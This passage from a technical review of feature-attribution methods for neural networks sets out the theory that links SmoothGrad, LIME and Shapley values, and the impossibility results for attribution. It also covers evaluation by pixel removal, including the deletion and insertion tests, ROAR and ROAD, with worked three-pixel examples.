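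### Models that only answer through an interface

Many commercial models now answer questions about pictures in free text, so their interfaces may offer no class score. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, compared the model's answers instead. PixelSHAP first uses separate software to find and outline the objects in the picture. It then hides different sets of objects and asks the model the same question each time. To measure how similar each answer is to the original one, it converts both to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and takes the cosine similarity. Finally, it computes Shapley values for the objects from these similarities.

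Goldshmidt tested PixelSHAP on two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two open ones, using questions that each required attention to one particular object. PixelSHAP ranked that object first in 61% of cases for GPT-4o and 67% for Gemini, compared with 37% for always choosing the most central object. A map took less than a minute for either model because a picture has only a few objects to hide. But GPT-4o had written the questions and named the correct objects, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

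The results here also depended on how objects were hidden. Covering an object exactly along its outline left a silhouette that the model could often recognize, while covering it with a rectangle also hid parts of its neighbours. A rectangle that left neighbouring objects uncovered gave the best results on most measures.

To save queries, PixelSHAP first hides each object alone and then adds a sample of combinations. Goldshmidt cites earlier work in which the scores from hiding one item at a time had a 92% correlation with exact Shapley values. But suppose two pedestrians are crossing a street and the model answers "A pedestrian is crossing the street". Hiding either one alone leaves the answer true, just as blackening either pixel leaves the three-pixel network's score at 1, so only combinations that hide both can show that the pedestrians matter. Comparing whole answers is also a problem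 because a change in wording lowers the similarity even when the claim the user cares about stays the same.

*UNBOX* (2026) works with image classifiers that return only probabilities, but it describes in words what the classifier seems to associate with a whole class, rather than mapping the evidence in an individual picture. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) explains language models that return only text, without querying them at the time of explanation. The method collects prompts and responses from the model and trains a second network, the surrogate, to score how well a sentence in a response fits a sentence in its prompt. A small third network learns from these scores to estimate how much each sentence of a new prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the answer. This moves the work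 from each explanation to the training, which has to be repeated for every model. Because the method doesn't test the model on changed versions of the prompt, its explanation can be faithful only to the extent that the surrogate has learned how the model behaves.

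## Evidence from theory: when methods agree and what none can guarantee

White-box and black-box methods can converge on the same map. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved this in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) for SmoothGrad, a white-box method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME (continuous LIME), a variant of LIME that uses only the network's outputs. C-LIME adds random noise to every input value instead of hiding segments of a picture, as ordinary LIME does. It then records the score of each noisy copy and fits a linear function to the scores by ordinary least squares, with equal weights.

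If both methods use Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected value for pixel i is the same in both maps:

cov(ai, f(a)) / σ²,

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance. The covariance is positive if copies in which the pixel happens to be brighter tend to score higher. "Expected" refers to the value that each method settles on as the number of copies grows.

For the white image in the three-pixel network, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives each of the first two pixels about 0.08. Someone who could see only the scores would find a covariance of about 0.02 between either pixel and the score. Dividing that covariance by σ² = 0.25 gives the same 0.08.

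### Why the two maps are equal

The C-LIME half of the proof uses standard regression. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance divided by the variance, and because the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, each pixel's slope can be calculated separately.

SmoothGrad's half uses Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian noise. Take a single pixel with value x, and let p(a) be the bell curve that gives the probability density of its noisy value a. The slope of this curve is p′(a) = −(a − x) × p(a) / σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from the score to the bell curve:

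E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da = −∫ f(a) p′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da.

The left side is SmoothGrad's expected value, and the last integral is the covariance of a and f(a). The boundary terms vanish because the bell curve falls to zero quickly. The same argument works for each pixel of a larger image. The kinks in a ReLU network don't matter because the lemma needs a derivative only almost everywhere.

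Because the maps are equal, they also fail on the same inputs. With σ = 0.2, nearly every noisy copy of the white image scores exactly 1, so the regression has almost no variation to fit and C-LIME returns the same blank map as SmoothGrad. Agreement between the two shows that there were enough samples, but it isn't independent evidence that the map is right.

The two methods also share a stability guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the gradient's size never exceeds some limit, the expected maps for two similar inputs differ by at most a multiple of the distance between the inputs. The multiple is proportional to that limit divided by σ and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. More noise therefore makes the map more stable, though a stable map isn't necessarily faithful.

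### How many runs each method needs

In practice the number of copies is limited, so Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how many are enough. For an input with d values, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, these numbers are sufficient:

- SmoothGrad: n ≥ C × (G/ε)² × ln(d/δ), where G is the largest possible size of the gradient.
- C-LIME: n ≥ C × d × ln(d/δ) / m², where m depends on ε, σ and the size of the input vector.

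C stands for an unspecified constant, which may differ between the two bounds. The important difference is C-LIME's extra factor of d. If δ is 0.05, moving from a table with 15 measurements to a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, which has 150,528 values, raises the logarithm from 5.7 to 14.9. SmoothGrad's bound therefore grows by a factor of 2.6. C-LIME's bound grows by a factor of about 26,000 if m stays the same, and by more if the photograph's greater vector length makes m smaller.

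These figures show how each bound grows, but not which method converges faster, because the bounds rest on different assumptions. SmoothGrad's assumes a limit on the gradient, while C-LIME's assumes that the score stays between −1 and 1. Both are also loose upper bounds. On small networks with 2 to 15 inputs, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two maps nearly matched after about 100 copies, far fewer than the theory required. The maps also converged faster with less noise, even though C-LIME's bound grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The researchers suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis.

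For photographs, though, C-LIME needs far more runs than SmoothGrad. Its linear function has 150,529 unknowns, one slope per input value plus a constant. Each run without gradients returns one score, so least squares has no unique answer with fewer than 150,529 runs. A backward pass returns all 150,528 rates of change at once, and SmoothGrad's maps change little after 50 noisy copies of the image.

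So in this case white-box access makes the map faster to compute but no more accurate. With 15 inputs, it isn't even much faster. A black-box user can also reduce the difference in speed by grouping the pixels into, say, 50 segments, though the map then shows less detail.

### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this kind of result to eight methods. It shows that each method finds the linear function that best imitates the network on altered versions of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input (the neighbourhood) and in whether the linear function must match the network's score or its gradient. The table also gives each method's map for the white three-pixel image, with a black baseline where one is needed.

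| Method | Altered inputs | Has to match | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Gradient | (0, 0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian noise | Gradient | (0.08, 0.08, 0) |
| C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian noise | Score | (0.08, 0.08, 0) |
| Gradient times input | Whole image dimmed very slightly | Gradient | (0, 0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole image dimmed by any amount | Gradient | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
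| Occlusion | One pixel hidden | Change in score | (0, 0, 0) |
| LIME, equal weights | Any set of pixels hidden | Score | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Kernel SHAP | Any set hidden, mostly very few or nearly all | Score | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The maps differ according to which altered images a method tries, not whether it has white-box or black-box access. Methods whose altered images all stay in the flat region return zeros, whether or not they use gradients, while methods that also try much darker images find the two pixels.

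Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which the same network illustrates. No linear function matches min(1, x1 + x2) everywhere, and even the best one, the equal-weights LIME fit, is off by 0.25 for some images. The gradient's blank map corresponds to a constant score of 1, which is exactly right near the white image but off by 1 at the black one. In general, however accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any such explanation can achieve, here 0.25. Han and colleagues prove this by choosing a neighbourhood that includes the input where the explanation does worst. The best map is therefore undefined until the user says which changes to the input matter.

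To help users choose a method, Han and colleagues propose checking whether its explanation of a linear network equals the network's weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five give each weight multiplied by its input, so they measure contribution rather than sensitivity. For the earlier model of two investments, the methods that pass would give each investment's return per dollar, and the other five would give the amount it contributes. For continuous inputs, Han and colleagues recommend methods that pass, but someone who wants to know where the predicted capital came from should prefer a method that fails.

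Their experiments suggest that testing maps by changing the input partly favors methods that make the same kind of change as the test. They explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates life expectancy from 20 national statistics, then altered the statistics that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly move the prediction. The five methods based on hiding or dimming did best when they set those statistics to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

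Some methods don't fit the scheme at all. Guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation are among them.

### What the axioms rule out

Another way to choose a method is by axioms, properties that any good map should have. Completeness is one of the most common. Another, usually called sensitivity, requires that a pixel get a nonzero value if it alone differs from the baseline and the score changes. The gradient fails this requirement on saturated inputs. This meaning of sensitivity is separate from the one contrasted with contribution. Implementation invariance requires the same map for any two networks that give the same score for every possible input.

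The definitions of the methods settle which of them meet each axiom:

| Method | Completeness | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | No | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
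| Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A black-box method that depends only on scores automatically satisfies implementation invariance, because it cannot distinguish two networks with identical scores. White-box methods can violate this property when they replace the true gradient with a different rule.

Each axiom rules out one particular fault and little else. Occlusion satisfies the sensitivity axiom but still gives the white image a blank map, because the axiom covers only images that differ in one pixel, and the white image differs from black in three. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the two methods covered by the next theorem, satisfy all three axioms, which is a large part of their appeal.

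### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per input value, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the network is smooth enough along the path from the baseline. Later mathematicians had to add this smoothness condition to the original proof.

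Suppose a network's score depends on a single pixel with a brightness of 0.8, and the user wants to know what happens if the brightness moves anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. The baseline is black. Completeness then forces the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. Here are four possible networks, with straight lines between the listed points:

| Network | Score at 0 | At 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | Attribution | Gradient at 0.8 |
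|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Networks A, B and C all get an attribution of 0.5, although brightening the pixel slightly does nothing in A, raises the score in B and lowers it in C. Network D behaves exactly like B near 0.8 but gets an attribution of zero. A positive value therefore doesn't mean that increasing the input raises the score, and a zero doesn't mean that the input has no effect.

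The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a network that has both, by adjusting its slope further away. They need two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. A black baseline does so for any pixel that isn't nearly black.
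- The possible networks include ones that combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

A user might apply a rule, however elaborate, that turns a complete and linear method's attributions into a yes or no about the network's behaviour near the input. Across all possible networks, the rule's guaranteed rate of correct "yes" answers can't exceed its worst-case rate of wrong "yes" answers, so it offers no better guarantee than a coin flip.

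This covers two common uses of attribution. One is recourse, where a rejected loan applicant asks whether raising or lowering a quantity would improve the decision. The other is finding spurious features, where a hospital asks whether a watermark's pixels affect an X-ray classifier at all. Bilodeau and colleagues also object to Liu and colleagues' 2021 analysis of cancer trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

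Some methods are both complete and linear, and they divide the score among the inputs. The theorem shows that these methods can't guarantee answers to questions about small changes. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

### What escapes the theorem

The gradient correctly shows that, near 0.8, the score in the table is flat for network A, rises for B and D, and falls for C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether the score responds to a change, if the change is small enough. For linear networks, the gradient is also reliable for larger changes, because these networks behave the same way near the input as everywhere else.

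A user can also avoid this limit by changing the input many times within the range of interest and watching the score. If the score can't change faster than a known rate, enough queries will find an effect with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary independently. For ten watermark pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the effects above 1%. A user who only wants to know whether painting over the watermark changes this one score can paint over it and run the network once more.

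The theorem concerns worst cases, and real networks may be better behaved, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence beyond the worst case. They prove that for a simple family of curved functions of one input, with a baseline that averages zero, the attribution has the wrong sign for the local slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and measured how the scores responded as one input moved within 10% of its range. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on almost every task. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables of measurements, but on images every method was close to guessing.

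The image result is weaker evidence than it looks because each question was about a single pixel. People read maps by region, and one pixel usually has a tiny effect. The results for tabular data are stronger evidence.

Gradients are also subject to an impossibility result. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the functions a model might be, given its observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these candidates to a less complex set, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. If we know only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is not informative, because a function can have that gradient and do almost anything elsewhere. Shapley values are likewise uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

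Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as gently curving functions or shallow trees. An explanation can also be informative if it is guaranteed to hold throughout a region. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assumptions or guarantees, current explanations are meaningless for auditing, and they doubt that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong for trained networks, which are not arbitrary functions. But nobody has shown how much training restricts them, so the burden of proof is on whoever relies on the map.

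### How often methods disagree, and why

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought the raw values of different methods weren't comparable, so they instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

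The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. For example, one method's top three features might be salary, credit score and age, and another's might be credit score, salary and debt. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0. The researchers applied the measures to six methods on two tables of personal data, one set of news texts and one set of photographs. Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation in these comparisons below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

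In a separate online study of 25 data scientists, 86% resolved such conflicts by rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them.

Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from it, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

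Even two calculations that are both called "Shapley values" can fill in a hidden pixel differently. Suppose a network's score is x1, and in the training data a second pixel x2 always has the same value as x1, black (0) or white (1) equally often. For a white image, one version replaces a hidden pixel with a random value from the data and gives (0.5, 0). The other infers the hidden pixel from the visible one. If x2 is white, x1 must be white too, so this version gives (0.25, 0.25) and credits a pixel that the network ignores. Both are complete, since each pair adds up to 0.5, the difference between the score and its average. The first version suits questions about what the network uses, and the second suits questions about what can be inferred from the pixels.

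Random sampling and correlated inputs also cause disagreement that unstated choices can't explain. Sampling makes some methods give different results each time they run. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, point out that when features are correlated, a method that only queries the network can divide the credit among them in several ways. They also doubt that an ordinary network has one true attribution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. If one trained copy of a network uses the left of two matching pixels and another copy uses the right, a ranking that is faithful to both copies has to reverse between them. Ranking the pixels as tied would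 be stable but incomplete, because it would no longer put every pixel in order.

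## Evidence from removing the highlighted pixels

Theory shows how a method can fail, but not how often it fails on trained networks and real photographs. To test this, researchers usually remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how quickly the class score falls. If the score barely changes, the network probably didn't need those pixels.

### The deletion and insertion tests

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two most common versions of this test alongside RISE, their method of averaging random masks. In the deletion test, software removes pixels from the photograph a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and runs the network after every step. It then plots the class score against the share of pixels removed and measures the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the photograph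 and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

For the white image in the three-pixel network, f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2), a deletion test takes four runs. Suppose a map ranks the pixels in the order 1, 2, 3. The score is 1 at the start, still 1 without the first pixel, and 0 from the moment the second pixel goes. The curve therefore has three strips, each 1/3 wide, with average heights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the area is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. If the map puts the ignored third pixel first, the score stays at 1 for two removals and the area is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.83. The table adds a third order and the insertion test, with a black image as the starting point:

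| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |

The order 1, 3, 2 gets the best possible insertion area, because pixel 1 alone is enough for the full score, but the worst possible deletion area, because the score doesn't fall until both useful pixels are gone.

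Both tests depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to build a new method. RISE's map of the white image, (1, 1, 0.75), and Integrated Gradients' map, (0.5, 0.5, 0), rank the pixels in the same order, so they get the same deletion area, although only Integrated Gradients gives the ignored pixel a zero. The gradient's map, (0, 0, 0), has no order, so its score is either 0.5 or 0.83, depending on how the software breaks ties.

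The tests also need a baseline to stand in for missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected a plain canvas for insertion because the restored pixels can form a misleading shape, such as an oval that the network labels "balloon". For deletion, they set removed pixels to a constant rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they imply that the class score responds to the baseline as well as to the missing evidence.

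### RISE against Grad-CAM

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on both tests for VGG16. Its scores on ResNet50 varied by less than 0.001 across three repetitions, so the randomness of its masks doesn't explain its lead on that network. RISE may have led on the deletion test because both set hidden pixels to zero, and Han and colleagues found that tests partly favour methods that make the same kind of change. But its lead was larger on the insertion test, which uses blur.

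The comparison is weaker evidence for black-box methods in general. Occlusion scored worse than Grad-CAM on both tests with both networks, and LIME scored better than Grad-CAM but in most cases only slightly. RISE also used eight times as many runs per photograph as LIME.

### Do black-box methods do better?

Muzellec and colleagues compared many more methods on 1,280 ImageNet photographs, and started from the premise that black-box methods outperform white-box ones. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score, where higher is better. They also tested their own correction, FORGrad, which filters the fine speckle out of white-box maps. The table gives their results for ResNet50:

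| Method | Access | Score | Score with filter | Seconds per 100 maps | Seconds with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | White-box | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| SmoothGrad | White-box | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | White-box | 0.24 | 0.31 | 42.7 | 41.8 |
| VarGrad | White-box | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| SquareGrad | White-box | 0.36 | 0.36 | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Gray-box | 0.31 | – | 5.24 | – |
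| Occlusion | Black-box | 0.17 | – | 368 | – |
| HSIC | Black-box | 0.33 | – | 456 | – |
| Sobol | Black-box | 0.34 | – | 578 | – |
| RISE | Black-box | 0.41 | – | 626 | – |

The main results table seems to list RISE at 0.34, but two appendix tables give 0.41. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because the main table marks SmoothGrad's filtered score of 0.37 as second best. Occlusion's score is also uncertain, since one appendix table has 0.20 instead of 0.17.

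These numbers don't support the premise. Before any filtering, VarGrad and SquareGrad scored slightly higher than Sobol and HSIC and took less than a tenth of the time. Occlusion scored lowest in the main table. Only RISE scored higher than every white-box method, and it took about 15 times as long as SquareGrad. The appendix gives spreads of 0.03 to 0.05 around these scores, so the order of VarGrad, SquareGrad, HSIC and Sobol is uncertain.

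The ranking also changes with the network. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, VarGrad fell to −0.09 and SquareGrad to −0.02, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.11, close to Sobol's 0.12 and RISE's 0.13. On a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 0.19, just above RISE and just below HSIC. A black-box method had the best unfiltered score on all three networks, though not always the same one, and on each network at least one white-box method scored close to a black-box method.

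Muzellec and colleagues also used μFidelity, which tests whether hiding random sets of pixels lowers the network's score more when the map gives those pixels higher values. On ResNet50, RISE had the lowest μFidelity of any method, 0.34, although it did best on another removal test. Sobol and HSIC tied for the highest, 0.47.

The scores probably overstate the filter's benefit somewhat, because Muzellec and colleagues tuned the filter on the same score used to evaluate it, though with different photographs, and didn't tune the black-box methods comparably. Across networks and methods, they found strong evidence that filtering raised the insertion area (a Bayes factor of 11.3) but little evidence that it lowered the deletion area (1.8). On ConvNeXt, filtering worsened Integrated Gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07.

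Scores from different papers aren't comparable either. On a ResNet50, the areas in Petsiuk and colleagues' table differ by 0.62 for RISE and 0.55 for Grad-CAM, far above the 0.41 and 0.31 here.

### The off-distribution objection

As a control, Muzellec and colleagues made random maps that had nothing to do with the network. Some highlighted a smooth blob at a random position, and others scattered the blob's pixels over the whole picture. The deletion area was 0.205 for the blobs, 0.138 for the scattered pixels and 0.127 for the plain gradient. The gradient was therefore hardly better than scattered pixels on the deletion test, and most of its advantage over them came from insertion (0.316 against 0.179).

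Scattered holes lower the class score quickly because they make the photograph unlike the training images. The main objection to removal tests is that a drop in the score may be caused by the holes themselves rather than by the loss of evidence the network was using.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a normally trained ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the first network couldn't use it.

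### Retraining after removal: ROAR

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the objection is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain. It has four steps:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each damaged training set, five times over.
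4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information. The inputs were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as inputs were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

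On three sets of photographs, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and usually worse. They also failed to beat a simple edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad didn't help, although it takes 15 times as many gradient calculations. But VarGrad and SquareGrad did far better than random on all three datasets. The study included no black-box methods.

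The finding that popular methods are worse than random depends on how the pixels are ranked. When Hooker and colleagues squared the three basic methods' values before ranking the pixels, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only if some values are negative, so the original rankings must have kept the signs and put strongly negative pixels last. That is a poor way to rank pixels in photographs, where the sign of a gradient is often a weak guide to importance. "Slightly better than random" is therefore a fairer description of the basic methods, though still a poor result.

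### What retraining gives up

ROAR's biggest weakness is that it never tests the network the map came from. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network as well. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures how well a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains the original network.

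*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two-pixel images. The correct label always equals the first pixel, and the second pixel is random. If a badly trained network relies on the second pixel, a faithful map marks that pixel. ROAR then removes it, and the retrained network classifies every image correctly using the first pixel, so the faithful map fails ROAR's test. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets a perfect result. ROAR is therefore unsuitable for testing whether a map reveals a network's reliance on irrelevant inputs, which is one of the main uses of attribution maps.

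Redundant evidence causes a similar problem. If two pixels always match and the network uses only one, a correct map highlights that one. After that pixel is removed, the retrained network uses the other, so accuracy doesn't drop until both are gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore recommend testing several levels of removal, since a sudden drop at a later level can reveal a set of redundant pixels.

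*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map highlights exactly the pixels that show the bird in each photograph, removing them leaves a bird-shaped gray patch, and the retrained network may recognize the species from the outline. If it does, accuracy stays high and the map looks worse than it is.

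Finally, ROAR strongly favours smooth maps. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing half of each photograph in a dataset covering 200 bird species. The retrained network was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered at random, and 28% accurate when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. ROAR rates the rectangle much higher because removing it lowered accuracy more, even though neither method uses the network.

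They then blurred the maps from real attribution methods, along with a few control maps, and repeated the test. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as a better result on this test, in 76 of 81 comparisons. The blur can't have added information about the network, because it used only the map. Before blurring, a map's smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found the same effect on a smaller scale, when smoothing one method's maps made its ROAR result match Grad-CAM's.

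The bias may explain part of VarGrad and SquareGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. It could also affect FORGrad's scores, because FORGrad's filter is a kind of blur. But a blur that adds no information can still improve a ranking by averaging out noise, so a better score after blurring may reflect a better ranking. Muzellec and colleagues' control also supports FORGrad. In their test without retraining, random blobs scored −0.018 and scattered random pixels 0.041, so smoothness alone didn't raise the score.

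ROAR also takes far more computation than a deletion test, which requires no training. Hooker and colleagues created 540 damaged datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

### Less detectable replacements: ROAD

Another approach is to make the holes left by removed pixels less conspicuous. Rong and colleagues' 2022 method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder for a network to detect. This reduces how much information leaks through the mask's shape, and a tester can apply ROAD to the original network without retraining.

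However, the replacement may put back the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Suppose the white image's three pixels lie in a row and the test removes the first two. Averaging outward from the remaining white pixel fills both gaps with white, so the score stays at 1. In a photograph, the same happens to any evidence that can be predicted from its surroundings, such as the middle of a uniformly coloured wing. Filling large areas creates the opposite problem, because a smooth fill doesn't look like a photograph.

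ROAD also tends to give smoother maps better scores. In a version of the test that retrains the network, Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons, two more than under ROAR. They recommend publishing a measure of each map's smoothness next to its score.

### Models trained on masked inputs

The most thorough reply is to train the network on incomplete inputs from the start, so that it is used to missing pieces. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. Training replaces a random share of the words, from none to all of them, with a mask symbol, and the model learns to reconstruct the originals. To measure how much a word mattered to an output, a user masks it and records the change in the output's score. Because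 the model has seen masked text throughout its training, the change no longer includes a reaction to an unfamiliar symbol.

Only people who control the training can use this method, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished classifier. A developer who wants it has to accept a particular kind of model. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had 2 to 16 times more training compute. That is at most a modest loss in performance, but the model also contains a layer of human-readable concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

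Familiar masks don't solve some older problems. Masking one word at a time misses redundant evidence, just as occlusion does. A model that has learned to guess missing words may also guess the hidden word. The word's score then measures what it added to the surrounding text, which can be very little even if the model normally reads that word. An image classifier trained on photographs with missing patches could have the same problem.

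### How the settings changed the verdict on breast MRI

Vision transformers offer a partial way around the baseline without special training. Because they treat a picture as a set of patches, software can leave a patch out of the attention calculation altogether, and nothing has to stand in for it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared this attention masking with three ordinary baselines on a classifier that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The table gives deletion areas for a random ranking and four of the methods on 116 test scans, with lower values better:

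| Ranking | Black | Scan's darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

(HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, while Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine gradients with attention weights.)

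When patches are replaced with black, the methods perform about the same as a random ranking. The black used was far darker than anything in the scans, so covering a few patches in any position was probably enough to ruin the prediction. When patches are removed by attention masking instead, Grad-CAM does much better than a random ranking. Someone who had run only the black-patch test would have concluded that none of these maps were useful.

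Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the first two places with every replacement, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the replacement less strongly than the researchers conclude. The replacement did affect the order of these two methods and whether the test could separate good maps from random ones at all. Their order also depended on how much of the curve was counted. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout beat Grad-CAM by 0.110 to 0.117.

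Whether a map covered one class or all of them mattered just as much. Attention weights are the same for every class, so the researchers averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes to make them comparable. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, which is close to random and worse than attention rollout's 0.413. A method can therefore score better only because its map is for one class and the other method's map is for all of them.

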